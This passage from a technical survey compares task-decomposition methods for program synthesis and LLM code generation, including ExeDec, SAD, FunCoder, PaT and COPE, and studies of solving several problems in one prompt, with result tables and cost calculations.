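Most of the improvement comes from writing one line at a time and running it before writing the next. Subgoals add five to seven points on unfamiliar programs but lower the score by more than three points on familiar list programs. ExeDec also depends on its search. When each method could keep only one candidate, writing the whole program at once worked best on familiar list programs, scoring 50.7% to ExeDec's 39.1%. Little of the gain comes from the extra network. A smaller version of ExeDec, with about as many total parameters as the single-network methods, scored only 1.4 points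 lower on average than the full version.

The decomposer appeared weaker than the solver. On familiar list programs, its first choice matched the reference subgoal 55.8% of the time, while the solver, given the reference subgoal, wrote a line that behaved correctly 98.9% of the time. The 55.8% figure understates the decomposer's ability because a list task often has several valid solutions and only one counts as a match.

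### When subgoals get in the way

A wrong subgoal can make the solution to an easy task longer. *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) gives an example in which ExeDec had to turn [42, −48] into [42, 42]. A single operation, the running maximum, does this, but the decomposer predicted [−48, 42] as the subgoal, so the solver sorted the list. In the next step, the solver took the larger number at each position in the original and sorted lists, which gave [42, 42]. The program was correct but one line longer than necessary. On another task that needed only the running maximum, ExeDec used six lines.

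In both cases the solver recovered from the bad subgoals, which suggested that it might not need the decomposer. Zenkner and colleagues removed the decomposer and gave the solver the final output as its target at every step. On Deepcoder, this version did only slightly worse than ExeDec overall, but it struggled on programs longer than those in training. Much of ExeDec's success on lists therefore seems to come from calling the solver repeatedly and running its code.

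The same group then tried using subgoals for only part of each program. *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) describes their system, TIIPS, which first attempts a task with no subgoals. If that fails, it starts over with a subgoal for the first step only, then for the first two steps, and so on. The solver was the same in every condition, and each method got the same number of attempts.

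| Unfamiliar programs | No subgoals | Subgoal at every step (ExeDec) | Subgoals for the first steps only, as needed (TIIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Robustfill) | 6.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Lists (Deepcoder) | 12.0% | 11.8% | 20.1% |

On text, subgoals account for nearly all of the improvement. On lists, bad subgoals cancel out the benefit of good ones. When the test programs used two kinds of list operations in the reverse of the order seen in training, using subgoals at every step lowered the solve rate from 16.6% to 14.3%, while TIIPS reached 26.6%. TIIPS works around an unreliable decomposer by trying different amounts of guidance, but it doesn't improve the subgoals.

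### Training the decomposer against the solver

ExeDec's decomposer is trained to imitate reference subgoals, without regard to whether the solver can use the subgoals it predicts. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn et al., 2026) shows how this can go wrong on a task that turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. A decomposer trained by imitation predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] as the first subgoal. This matches the correct subgoal, [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], in three of five positions, so it is close to correct when judged only by similarity to the reference.

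However, no single operation can produce it, so the solver has no correct line to write. `Map` treats equal numbers alike, but the two 1s in the input would have to become 0 and −1. Sorting, selecting and reordering can't produce the 7, which isn't in the input. A running total or running maximum leaves the first number, 9, unchanged. A subgoal further from the reference might have been more useful if it had led the solver to the right line.

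Solver-Aware Decomposition (SAD), published in August 2026, adds this information to the training. Zenkner and colleagues first train a solver and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes. At each training step, the decomposer produces two subgoals, one drawn at random from its predictions and one that it currently considers most likely. The frozen solver reads each of them, and the reward is higher the more probable the solver makes the correct line of code. The difference between the two rewards is

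A = log P(correct line | random subgoal) − log P(correct line | most likely subgoal).

If the solver would write `Map (-2)` with probability 0.6 after the random subgoal and 0.2 after the most likely one, A is log 3, or about 1.1 (treating the line as a single token). Training makes the random subgoal more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. Unlike Decugis and colleagues, who score whole programs, Zenkner and colleagues score each subgoal separately and train only the decomposer.

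SAD keeps the imitation training alongside this reward. When Zenkner and colleagues removed it, the decomposer soon matched the reference subgoals only 2–9% of the time. The solver could still get the right line from many of these strange subgoals on the training tasks, but the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. (They tested this version with a single seed, meaning one training run from one random starting point.)

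Training the decomposer with imitation alone takes five to six hours on one GPU, and adding the reward makes training about 30% longer. Running the finished system takes the same amount of compute either way. But each new solver requires a newly trained decomposer, and the reward requires a known correct program for every training task, which is available for randomly generated list programs but not for most requests for ordinary software.

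### Fewer matching subgoals, more solved tasks

The main comparison is between a decomposer trained by imitation alone and one trained with SAD, using the same solver, training data and search. Each figure is an average over five seeds. Lambdabeam extends Deepcoder by letting the solver choose the numbers in its arithmetic and write conditions. The networks were trained on programs of one to four lines, so the five-line programs are longer than any in the training data.

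| Tasks | Decomposer | Subgoal matches the reference | Solver writes the reference line | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder, 1–4 lines | Imitation | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| | SAD | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Deepcoder, 5 lines | Imitation | 63.3% | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| | SAD | 21.5% | 79.8% | 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam, 1–4 lines | Imitation | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| | SAD | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
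| Lambdabeam, 5 lines | Imitation | 48.5% | 41.3% | 28.5% |
| | SAD | 21.4% | 49.0% | 32.5% |

SAD's subgoals match the reference less than half as often as the imitating decomposer's, yet the solver writes the right line more often and the system solves more tasks. Zenkner and colleagues stress that the relative gain is larger on longer programs. On Deepcoder, it is 22% for longer programs and 11% for shorter ones. In percentage points, however, the gain on Deepcoder is about the same for both lengths, and on Lambdabeam it is smaller for the longer programs. Without retraining, SAD also solved 42% of 129 list puzzles that other researchers had designed to study how people learn rules, while the imitating decomposer solved 33%.

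A wrong intermediate result can still lead to the right code because the solver treats the subgoal only as a hint. If the decomposer gets one number wrong but the solver still writes `Map (-2)`, the software runs that line and stores the correct list, so the wrong number does no harm. In the 87.2% of steps where the solver wrote the reference line, the program therefore followed the reference split exactly. In those steps, SAD had kept the same sub-problem and found a better way to point the solver to it.

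The tasks that only SAD solved are better evidence that the split itself should depend on the solver. Zenkner and colleagues gave the same solver the correct reference subgoals at every step, and it still failed on about 63 of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks and 110 of 2,000 Lambdabeam tasks that SAD solved. Fewer than 2% of SAD's programs for these tasks were the same as the reference program.

In one of these tasks, the reference program takes five lines, including three successive subtractions of one list from another, and the solver couldn't write it even with every correct subgoal. SAD led the solver to a four-line program that halves the second list, multiplies it by the first, reverses the signs, and takes the larger of each result and the matching element of the original second list. For the inputs [3, 7, 1, 4] and [−3, −1], halving and rounding down gives [−2, −1], multiplying gives [−6, −7],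 and the last two lines give the required [6, 7]. This program may not compute the same function as the reference, because each task has only three given examples and one held-back example, and a different rule can fit all four.

Part of the mismatch between subgoals and solver may come from how Zenkner and colleagues trained their solver. ExeDec's solver learned to write a line that reaches a given subgoal. The solver in this comparison was given only the final output during training and learned to write the next line toward it, so the reference subgoals were unlike the targets it was trained on. On the shorter Deepcoder programs, the original ExeDec scored between the two decomposers, and SAD's lead over it was not statistically significant. SAD was clearly ahead of ExeDec on longer Deepcoder programs and on Lambdabeam.

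SAD made no difference on Robustfill, where both decomposers solved 94.1% of tasks with programs of familiar length and 90.8% of tasks with longer ones. Each step has to produce the beginning of the text that is still missing, so the order of the steps is fixed and the decomposer has few choices. Zenkner and colleagues had predicted this tie. It suggests that the gains on lists come from choosing better subgoals rather than from the additional training in general, although at 94% there was little left to gain.

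SAD has far more room to improve on list tasks. With the reference subgoals, the same solver solved 94.7% of the shorter Deepcoder tasks, 21 points more than with SAD, and 79.8% of the longer ones, 39 points more. Most of SAD's failures on Deepcoder therefore come from poor splits, since the solver could have written the code if given better subgoals. A better decomposer might not close the whole gap, because the reference subgoals come from running the correct program and reveal part of the answer.

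### The same loop with language models

A language model can fill both roles without additional training. Shi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 four worked examples and had it predict a subgoal and then write a line of Python at each of up to three steps. Zenkner and colleagues later ran a similar test with three open models from 2024 and up to five steps. The table gives the number of Deepcoder tasks solved out of 200.

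| Model, without fine-tuning | Whole program at once | With subgoals, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 25 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 15 | 20 |

Splitting tripled the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 8B solved, but only to 7.5%. The Qwen coding model improved slightly, and the general Qwen model did slightly worse with splitting. All the open-model figures come from single runs, so differences of two or five tasks mean little. To state a subgoal, a model has to work out the result of a line of code it hasn't written yet, and a model that is bad at this may gain nothing from splitting.

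The step-by-step approach also produces more text than writing the whole program at once. Even so, PaLM 2 solved 46 tasks with one step-by-step attempt at each, compared with 34 with five whole-program attempts, when the programs used ordinary Python. When they had to call an unfamiliar library instead, one step-by-step attempt and five whole-program attempts each solved 36.

Fine-tuning helped far more than splitting. Zenkner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 steps on Deepcoder tasks, with separate adapters (small sets of added weights) for the decomposer and the solver. This raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 56. They then froze the solver and trained the decomposer for another 250 steps, which raised the total to 61 with imitation alone and to 69 with SAD.

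This last difference is too small to settle whether SAD works for language models. Of the 18 tasks that only one of the two decomposers solved, SAD solved 13 and the imitating decomposer solved five. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. The experiment also used only one model and one training seed, and it didn't test programs longer than those in training.

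The small networks trained from scratch solved 73.6% of a harder set of Deepcoder tasks, so for a language this narrow, training on the right tasks matters more than model size. Neither *ExeDec* nor the SAD experiments include a much stronger language model working alone, so they don't show whether splitting tasks is cheaper than using one.

### Taking the split from a failed attempt

An impossible subgoal like [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] can't arise if the intermediate results come from code that has already run. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (Khan, Gulwani and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training any model. GPT-4o first tries to write the whole program. If the program fails, ordinary software extracts a part of it that might be right, and GPT-4o writes the rest.

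In their example, the program should turn "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" into "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU". The first attempt wrongly leaves the city in. There are three ways to continue:

- Keep the first operation, which splits the address at the commas, run it, and ask for a program that turns the pieces into the required output.
- Keep the whole faulty program, run it, and ask for a second program that corrects its output.
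- Keep the last operation, which joins two pieces of text with a comma, and ask for one program to produce each piece.

The first two always give GPT-4o real intermediate results, though these may not be useful. The third works backward, so GPT-4o has to guess what the two pieces should be. The software checks each guess by running the last operation on it and comparing the result with the required output. ExeDec and SAD don't check the split itself in this way.

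Khan and colleagues tested the method on 665 text-editing tasks that GPT-4o had failed to solve both directly and after up to four rounds of correcting its own program. Starting from the faulty program solved 115 tasks, keeping the first operation solved 86, and keeping the last operation solved 82. At least one of the three approaches solved 210 tasks (31.6%), with at most six model calls per task. With Excel formulas instead of Python, the total was 223 of 1,134 tasks (19.7%). This rate was lower partly because the software for reading and running Excel formulas was incomplete.

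These tasks are less varied than one would expect from their number, because Khan and colleagues created as many as 18 versions of each original task by choosing different examples to show. They also didn't give GPT-4o the same number of additional calls to write new whole programs, so it might have solved some of the 210 tasks in a few more attempts without any splitting.

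## FunCoder, PaT and COPE: when to plan and which model should plan

Khan and colleagues split a task only after GPT-4o had failed at it. Many systems, including FunCoder (2024), plan every task from the start, which uses extra tokens even when the model could have solved the task directly. PaT (2026) plans only after a failed attempt, and COPE (2025) also varies which of two models writes the plan.

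### How FunCoder splits a problem

*Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes FunCoder, in which the model splits the problem as it writes the code, rather than listing all the functions first as in Parsel. The model starts with the main function and may call helper functions that don't exist yet, giving only a header and a short description for each. It then writes each helper in the same way and may add more helpers, up to six levels deep.

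The model wrote each function before its helpers existed, so it may have used them incorrectly. FunCoder therefore works back up from the lowest-level functions. It chooses one version of each helper, then has the model rewrite the function that calls them, using their finished code as a reference.

To choose that version, FunCoder compares how the candidates behave. The model writes ten more versions of the function, which makes eleven with the original, and a set of inputs without expected outputs. Ordinary software runs every version on every input. The similarity of two versions f and g is

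sim(f, g) = (number of inputs on which f and g give the same output) / (number of inputs),

and FunCoder keeps the version with the highest total similarity to the others. A version that crashes or runs too long loses 100 points. For the main function, FunCoder also discards versions that fail the examples in the problem statement.

Suppose there are five versions and four inputs, and the correct outputs are 5, 8, 2 and 1:

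| Version | Outputs | Total similarity to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 8, 2, 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 5, 8, 2, 0 | 1.75 |
| C | 5, 8, 3, 1 | 1.75 |
| D | 4, 7, 2, 1 | 2.0 |
| E | 4, 7, 2, 1 | 2.0 |

FunCoder picks A, which is correct. DeepMind's AlphaCode groups programs with identical outputs and picks one from the largest group, so here it would pick D or E. When Chen and colleagues replaced FunCoder's selection rule with AlphaCode's, GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval dropped from 85.4% to 75.0%. But FunCoder will choose a mistake that most versions share, as majority votes did in Checkers Jumping.

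### What splitting and agreement each add

The HumanEval results for GPT-3.5 separate the parts of the method:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One whole program | 68.3% | 887 |
| Splitting, without rewriting the callers | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Splitting and rewriting | 78.7% | 3,343 |
| The same, choosing among 11 versions with generated tests | 80.5% | 5,408 |
| The same, choosing among 11 versions by agreement (FunCoder) | 85.4% | 5,402 |

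The full method uses six times as many tokens as generating a single program. CodeT, an earlier method, samples whole programs without splitting the task and chooses among them with tests the model wrote. With 11 programs from GPT-3.5, CodeT solved 81.1%, slightly more than FunCoder did when it chose with generated tests. Much of FunCoder's gain on these short functions may therefore come from choosing well among many versions rather than from splitting. FunCoder did better than CodeT on xCodeEval, a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces, where GPT-3.5 solved 20.2% alone, 23.2% with CodeT and 31.4% with FunCoder.

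FunCoder raised StableCode 3B, a small open model, from 61.0% to 81.0% on HumanEval, close to the 82.9% that GPT-4 scored in a single attempt without FunCoder. On the harder problems in xCodeEval, however, StableCode improved only from 2.8% to 6.2%, while GPT-4 without FunCoder solved 37.4%.

### Planning only after a failed attempt

*PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, ACL 2026) compared FunCoder's cost with that of using a larger model. It averaged results over HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python tasks), and versions of both with stricter tests. Qwen3-4B solved 76% of the tasks in one plain attempt. FunCoder raised this to 81% but cost 8.3 times as much. A plain attempt by Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, cost less than FunCoder with Qwen3-4B and solved 83%.

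Planning-after-Trial, or PaT, reverses the order:

1. A model writes five programs for the problem. A model also writes tests with expected outputs, which PaT adds to any examples in the problem statement. There are 6.7 generated tests per problem on average.
2. If any of the five programs passes every test, PaT returns it and stops.
3. If all five fail, a planner rewrites the main function so that it calls new helper functions. PaT treats each helper as a new problem, with five attempts first and a plan only if they fail, down to three levels.
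4. PaT assembles the program and runs the original tests again. If some still fail, the planner tries again with the working helpers in view.

PaT stops planning when a new program passes no more tests than the one before it, and returns the earlier program. Suppose the first attempt passes four of seven tests, and the programs from the first and second plans each pass six. PaT then returns the program from the first plan. Without this rule, one test with a wrong expected output could keep the planner running indefinitely, because a correct program would never pass all seven.

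Between 30% and 44% of HumanEval problems had at least one wrong test, depending on the Qwen3 model. On those problems, PaT usually rejects a correct program and makes a plan it doesn't need. Yoon and colleagues say 24% of problems need the planner, because a plain attempt fails on that many. But with Qwen3-4B, 37% of HumanEval problems had a wrong test, so PaT probably plans for more than 24% of problems.

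The opposite error, in which a wrong program passes all the tests, hurts accuracy more because the process then ends. Chen and colleagues found that about 30% of the StableCode programs that passed the model's own tests failed the real ones. FunCoder's agreement rule doesn't use expected outputs, but it always picks some version, so PaT can't use it to detect that all of them have failed.

### PaT's accuracy and cost

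The table gives costs relative to a plain attempt by Qwen3-32B, which is set to 1. The values are approximate because Yoon and colleagues report them against several different baselines.

| Method | Code writer | Planner | Average solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attempt | 4B | none | 76.1% | 0.15 |
| FunCoder | 4B | 4B | 81.2% | 1.2 |
| PaT | 4B | 4B | 83.1% | 0.7 |
| PaT | 4B | 32B | 84.8% | 0.9 |
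| Plain attempt | 32B | none | 83.4% | 1 |
| PaT | 8B | 8B | 85.6% | 1.3 |
| PaT | 8B | 32B | 87.4% | 1.6 |
| Best of five programs | 32B | none | 85.6% | 3.5 |
| PaT | 32B | 32B | 88.4% | 5.1 |
| FunCoder | 32B | 32B | 87.7% | 8.9 |

Across all six models tested, PaT scored higher than FunCoder at about 60% of the cost. With Qwen3-4B in both roles, PaT nearly matched a plain attempt by Qwen3-32B at about 30% lower cost.

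The savings depend on how many problems the model can solve without a plan. On xCodeEval, Qwen3-4B solved only 18.4% of problems in a plain attempt, 29.0% with FunCoder and 34.2% with PaT, but PaT cost 18 times as much as a plain attempt and FunCoder 13 times. At list prices, and assuming programs of similar length, 18 plain attempts by Qwen3-4B cost nearly as much as three by Qwen3-32B. Taking the best of five programs from Qwen3-32B cost as much as 3.3 of its plain attempts and solved 39.8%, so the larger model was probably better value on these problems. On the hardest group of problems, Qwen3-4B solved none with any method.

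PaT also split far more problems than FunCoder. With Qwen3-4B, FunCoder split 7% of the easy xCodeEval problems and 25% of the hardest ones, while PaT split 25% and 71%. FunCoder's prompt allows the model to split a function that is too hard, but the model rarely did so, even on problems it then got wrong. PaT's prompt states that a direct attempt has failed and requires the model to split the function. Some of the difference may come from this firmer wording, but a failed test seems to be a better guide to difficulty than the model's own estimate.

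### A small code writer with a large planner

PaT plans only some of the time, so using a more expensive planner adds relatively little to the total cost. Replacing an 8B planner with a 32B one, while the 8B model still wrote the code, added 1.8 points and raised the cost by about a quarter. Also using the 32B model to write the code added only one more point and more than tripled the cost.

Yoon and colleagues emphasize that pairing an 8B writer with a 32B planner costs only 31% as much as using the 32B model in both roles. But using the 32B model in both roles costs five times as much as a plain attempt by that model, Qwen3-32B. Compared with the plain attempt, the pair costs about 60% more and solves four more problems per hundred. Pairing a 4B writer with the 32B planner slightly outperforms the plain 32B model at slightly lower cost. This pair was also faster on HumanEval, taking 11.9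 seconds per problem compared with 14.2, although both models have to stay in memory.

How small the writer should be depends on what plans cost. In Yoon and colleagues' simplified model, a code writer can solve any problem up to difficulty p, at a cost of c per unit of difficulty, and the planner charges D for each part it creates. If the planner keeps splitting a very hard problem until the writer can solve every part, the total cost is proportional to

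c + D/p.

The D/p term grows as the writer gets weaker, because a weaker writer needs smaller parts and therefore more plans. Suppose a large model has c = 6 and p = 4, and a small one has c = 1 and p = 1. If D = 2, the small model costs 3 and the large one costs 6.5. If D = 10, the small model costs more, at 11 compared with 8.5 for the large one.

The formula assumes that every split divides the difficulty evenly and that the parts fit together. If one part stays as hard as the whole problem, more planning only uses more compute. The experiments with mixed pairs do little to test these assumptions, since they used only the easier benchmarks and not xCodeEval.

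### COPE: taking turns as planner and executor

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning*, also start with a small model and bring in a large one after a failure. Their system, COPE, has three stages:

1. The small model states the goal of the task in a sentence and then tries several times to solve it.
2. If that fails, the large model writes a guideline of one or two sentences, and the small model tries again with both the goal and the guideline.
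3. If that fails too, the large model solves the task itself, using its own guideline.

On coding tasks, COPE moves to the next stage when no program passes the task's tests. Its plans are hints for a single program, so COPE doesn't solve or test parts separately, as FunCoder and PaT do.

Lee and colleagues ran COPE on 500 MBPP problems with GPT-4o and EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, a small model from LG, and scored the results with hidden tests. EXAONE alone solved 42.2% in one attempt and 57.2% in several. GPT-4o alone solved 64.0%, and COPE solved 66.4% at about a quarter of GPT-4o's cost. The comparison favors COPE because the small model's computing counts as free and GPT-4o had only one attempt, with no tests to choose between programs.

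Most of the saving probably comes from trying the small model first. ABC, an earlier system that moves from smaller to larger models without writing plans, cost about the same as COPE and solved 63.2%. The plans may account for COPE's three-point lead, though ABC also differs in other ways, such as using a third model.

For code, Lee and colleagues report results only for the complete sequence, so it isn't clear which assignment of roles was responsible. They did compare assignments on 500 competition math problems, where the planner wrote a short guideline and the executor solved the problem:

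| Executor | No plan | Plan from Llama 3.2 1B | Plan from Llama 3.2 3B | Plan from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.2% | 23.2% | 26.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.8% | 32.8% | 37.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

(The paper's text credits the 36.4% to plans from Llama 3B, but its table of results gives GPT-4o-mini as the planner.)

Plans from the strongest model helped every model that followed them, but plans from the small models mostly hurt performance, even for the models that wrote them. Llama 1B did better when it stated only the goal, reaching 30.2% accuracy. Qwen3-4B's results on code were similar, in that only GPT-5.6-Sol's plans helped much.

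Even with a good plan, the small models did much worse than the planner. Llama 3B solved 53.0% of the math problems with GPT-4o-mini's guidelines, while GPT-4o-mini alone solved 73.8%. The gap was much smaller when the executor was EXAONE and had several attempts. Stopping COPE after its second stage, so that GPT-4o-mini only wrote plans, gave 71.8% accuracy at a seventh of the cost of using GPT-4o-mini alone.

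### Can a small model learn to plan?

An earlier study, *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), appears to reach the opposite conclusion about which role suits a small model. It uses distillation, in which a small model, here Vicuna-13B, learns to imitate the answers of a large one, here GPT-3.5. One copy of Vicuna learned to split a question into at most three sub-questions, and another learned to answer them. For example, "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" becomes a question about each player's age, followed by a comparison.

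| Splits the question | Answers it | GSM8K (school math) | DROP (questions about a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, distilled | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, distilled | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The distilled splitter did about as well as GPT-3.5, but the distilled solver did much worse, and its DROP score fell below what it was before training. The solver sometimes gave the answer to a sub-question as the final answer. The splitter also transferred better from GSM8K to DROP. After training on GSM8K alone, the splitter scored 51.1 on DROP, compared with 55.7 for GPT-3.5, while a solver trained on GSM8K scored 8.0.

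Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting a question mostly requires understanding it, while answering requires knowledge that is hard to fit into a small model. They tested only math and question answering, and code may well be different. Splitting a hard programming problem often requires finding the algorithm, as in Parsel's grid-coloring problem, while tests can catch a small model's mistakes in the individual functions. The GSM8K questions were also not very demanding to split, since untrained Vicuna did it almost as well as GPT-3.5.

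Distilling the splitter also saves only a small part of the total cost. On GSM8K, it cut the cost of splitting from $0.13 to $0.01, but GPT-3.5's answers still cost $0.62.

### When every problem gets a plan

*Enhancing Small Language Models for Code Generation via Strategic Decomposition and Filtering* (Perezhohin, Collao and Castelli, April 2026) shows how little a very weak planner can contribute. Llama 3.2 1B wrote ten strategies in English for each of the 100 Python classes in the ClassEval benchmark, which have about five methods each. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B then wrote the whole class with the strategies in its prompt as optional suggestions.

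Without strategies, the Qwen model got 10% of the classes right. With all ten strategies it got 11%, and with filtered strategies 13%. Filtering was necessary because Llama often wrote strategies for the example problems in its prompt instead of for the class it was given. A simple text search for names from those examples worked as well as having Llama judge its own strategies.

Perezhohin and colleagues report a 30% relative improvement, but this is a gain of only three classes. Even if the filtered strategies helped on three classes and hurt on none, two equally good methods that differed on three classes would have all three favor the same method one time in four. Perezhohin and colleagues also compare their system with models five to eight times its size, but DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, an older model, got 27% of the classes right without any strategies.

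The changes on individual classes were much larger. On a class that computes statistics, the Qwen model passed none of the tests without strategies, 31% with all ten, and 100% after the filter removed five irrelevant ones. On a class that reads command-line arguments, its success rate fell from 67% to zero with strategies, filtered or not. The model may have done better without advice because it had seen many similar programs in training. Planning every problem can therefore lower accuracy on some of them, as well as cost more.

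The cost side comes down to a short calculation. Let a be the cost of trying a problem directly and testing the result, b the cost of solving it with a plan, and q the chance that the direct attempt succeeds. Planning every problem costs b on average, and planning only after failure costs a + (1 − q)b. Trying first is cheaper whenever

a < q · b.

If solving a problem with a plan takes eight times as much compute as a direct attempt, then trying directly first and planning only after a failure saves compute on average once the model's direct attempts succeed more than one time in eight. Counting a direct attempt as 1 unit of compute, a model that solves three-quarters of its problems directly would use an average of 3 units per problem instead of 8. On problems that the model almost never solves directly, the first attempt is wasted, so it makes sense to plan at once or use a stronger model.

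The calculation assumes that the tests correctly distinguish working code from failing code. PaT's generated tests were accurate enough to save money on short functions, even though often a third or more of the problems had a wrong test. Where good tests are hard to write, a system can't identify which problems need a plan, so planning after failure loses much of its advantage.

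## Controlled tests: several sub-problems in one prompt or in separate prompts

Splitting a task usually gives the model a plan and also puts each part in its own prompt, without most of the other parts. FunCoder and PaT do both, so their results can't show how much each change contributes. A cleaner test uses problems that are already separate and varies only whether they appear together in one prompt or each in its own.

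### Why a second problem might get in the way

A language model writes a program one token at a time, scoring every candidate for the next token and converting the scores into probabilities. The scores depend on everything in the context, so a second problem in the prompt shifts them a little. Wolf and colleagues treat these shifts as random noise and calculate how they affect a whole program.

Suppose the right token and a wrong one each have probability 0.5. The right token's probability rises to 0.88 if noise raises its score by 2 relative to the wrong one, and falls to 0.12 if noise lowers it by 2. The average is still 0.5, but a program is correct only if every token is right. The chance of getting two such tokens right is 0.25 without noise, and 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, with one shift in each direction.

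Over a long program these losses multiply. For a task x that consists of two problems, x₁ and x₂, Wolf and colleagues prove that with high probability

N(P, x) ≥ N(P, x₁) · N(P, x₂) · e^(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4).

Here P is the model and N is the generation complexity, the average number of samples per correct solution. L₁ and L₂ are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions to the two problems. Δ is a lower limit on how much the noise takes off the logarithm of a correct token's probability, on average. In the example above, that average is 0.43. (The paper's formula for tasks with more parts leaves out the 4, apparently by mistake.)

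When only the combined program has a test, a model given the two problems in separate prompts needs N(P, x₁) · N(P, x₂) pairs of answers on average. If it solves each problem one time in five, that is 25 pairs. If both problems share a prompt and the exponential factor is 5, the model needs at least 125 answers.

The proof assumes the noise is bounded and symmetric, so the other problem's text is as likely to push the model toward the right token as away from it. This assumption fails when one part helps with another, for example by showing how the program stores a date. Wolf and colleagues mention this possibility but expect little help between parts that serve different purposes. The methods of a class are a clear exception, as the ClassEval-Pro results showed.

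A second condition is that the task doesn't have too many correct solutions, because the proof has to cover all of them. With the values Wolf and colleagues measured, the bound holds with 90% probability only if a 1,600-token solution has at most about 300 correct versions. Ten variables with two possible names each give 1,024 versions. The proof therefore doesn't cover most real programs, and the case for separate prompts depends on experiments.

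### What a second problem costs

Wolf and colleagues built 50 composite tasks for each experiment from pairs of unrelated problems, using only problems that the model solved at least one time in ten when given each one alone. For HumanEval, the model had to write two functions and a line that printed the product of their outputs. For CodeContests, it had to write one program that read both inputs in turn and printed both outputs. The model wrote 200 programs per task.

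| Model | Problems in the prompt | Samples needed, relative to separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Two from HumanEval | About 2 times for most tasks, up to 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Two from CodeContests | At least 5 times for most tasks, up to 20 |
| Mistral 7B | Two | About 2 times for most tasks, 10 for some |
| Llama 3 70B | Two from CodeContests | About 2 times for most tasks, 10 for some |
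| Llama 3 70B | Four, of which it had to solve two | At least 5 times for most tasks |

For Mistral, the paper's text gives a typical factor of 10, but its chart caption gives 2. The composite tasks had a pass rate of around 1 in 200, so many of these ratios are based on only one or two successes. The last row fits the noise explanation best, because the two extra problems made the task harder even though they required no work from the model.

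The evidence for exponential growth is weaker. Wolf and colleagues measured how probable the benchmarks' solutions were under Llama 3 8B, with and without the second problem. The ratio between the two probabilities grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens. At that rate, a 200-token solution would need about 22,000 times as many samples, but the factor in the sampling experiments was 5 to 20. The measured solutions are fixed texts that the model might never write itself, and Wolf and colleagues consider this test less reliable than the sampling.

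All these models are from 2024 and answer without reasoning at length first. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, with up to five LiveCodeBench problems per prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 70.6% of the problems one at a time and 63.1% in groups of two to five. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63.4% to 40.8%, and a 7B model trained on R1's answers fell from 37.6% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length, fell only from 26.9% to 24.0%.

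Much of this loss has little to do with noise in individual tokens. On competition math, R1 often skipped questions, and weaker models used most of their reasoning on the first question. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, separated the effect of extra text from that of extra work. They gave two newer models 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems under four conditions:

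| What the model saw | Qwen3.5-27B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 87% | 89% |
| A long passage of Shakespeare, then the problem | 85% | 88% |
| An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation | 81% | 83% |
| Two problems to solve in one prompt | 78% on each | 51% on the first, 86% on the second |

Adding only irrelevant text lowered scores by one or two points, while adding a second problem to solve lowered Qwen's by nine. If successes on the two problems are independent, Qwen gets both right 76% of the time in separate prompts and 61% in a shared one, so the shared prompt needs about 1.2 times as many samples. For gpt-oss the factor is about 1.8. On math problems, gpt-oss did equally well on the first and second question, so its 51% may partly reflect how it laid out two programs in one answer.

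Both models also used about 28% fewer reasoning tokens per problem when a prompt contained two problems, so sharing a prompt can save money. Qwen used about 26,000 reasoning tokens per solved problem with one problem per prompt and about 21,000 with two. For gpt-oss, the figures were nearly equal, at about 12,000 and 11,000.

The missing reasoning was mostly checking. In a test on math problems, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before it. On olympiad math, the resulting loss of accuracy was mainly on medium and hard problems.

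### When a part is harder than the whole

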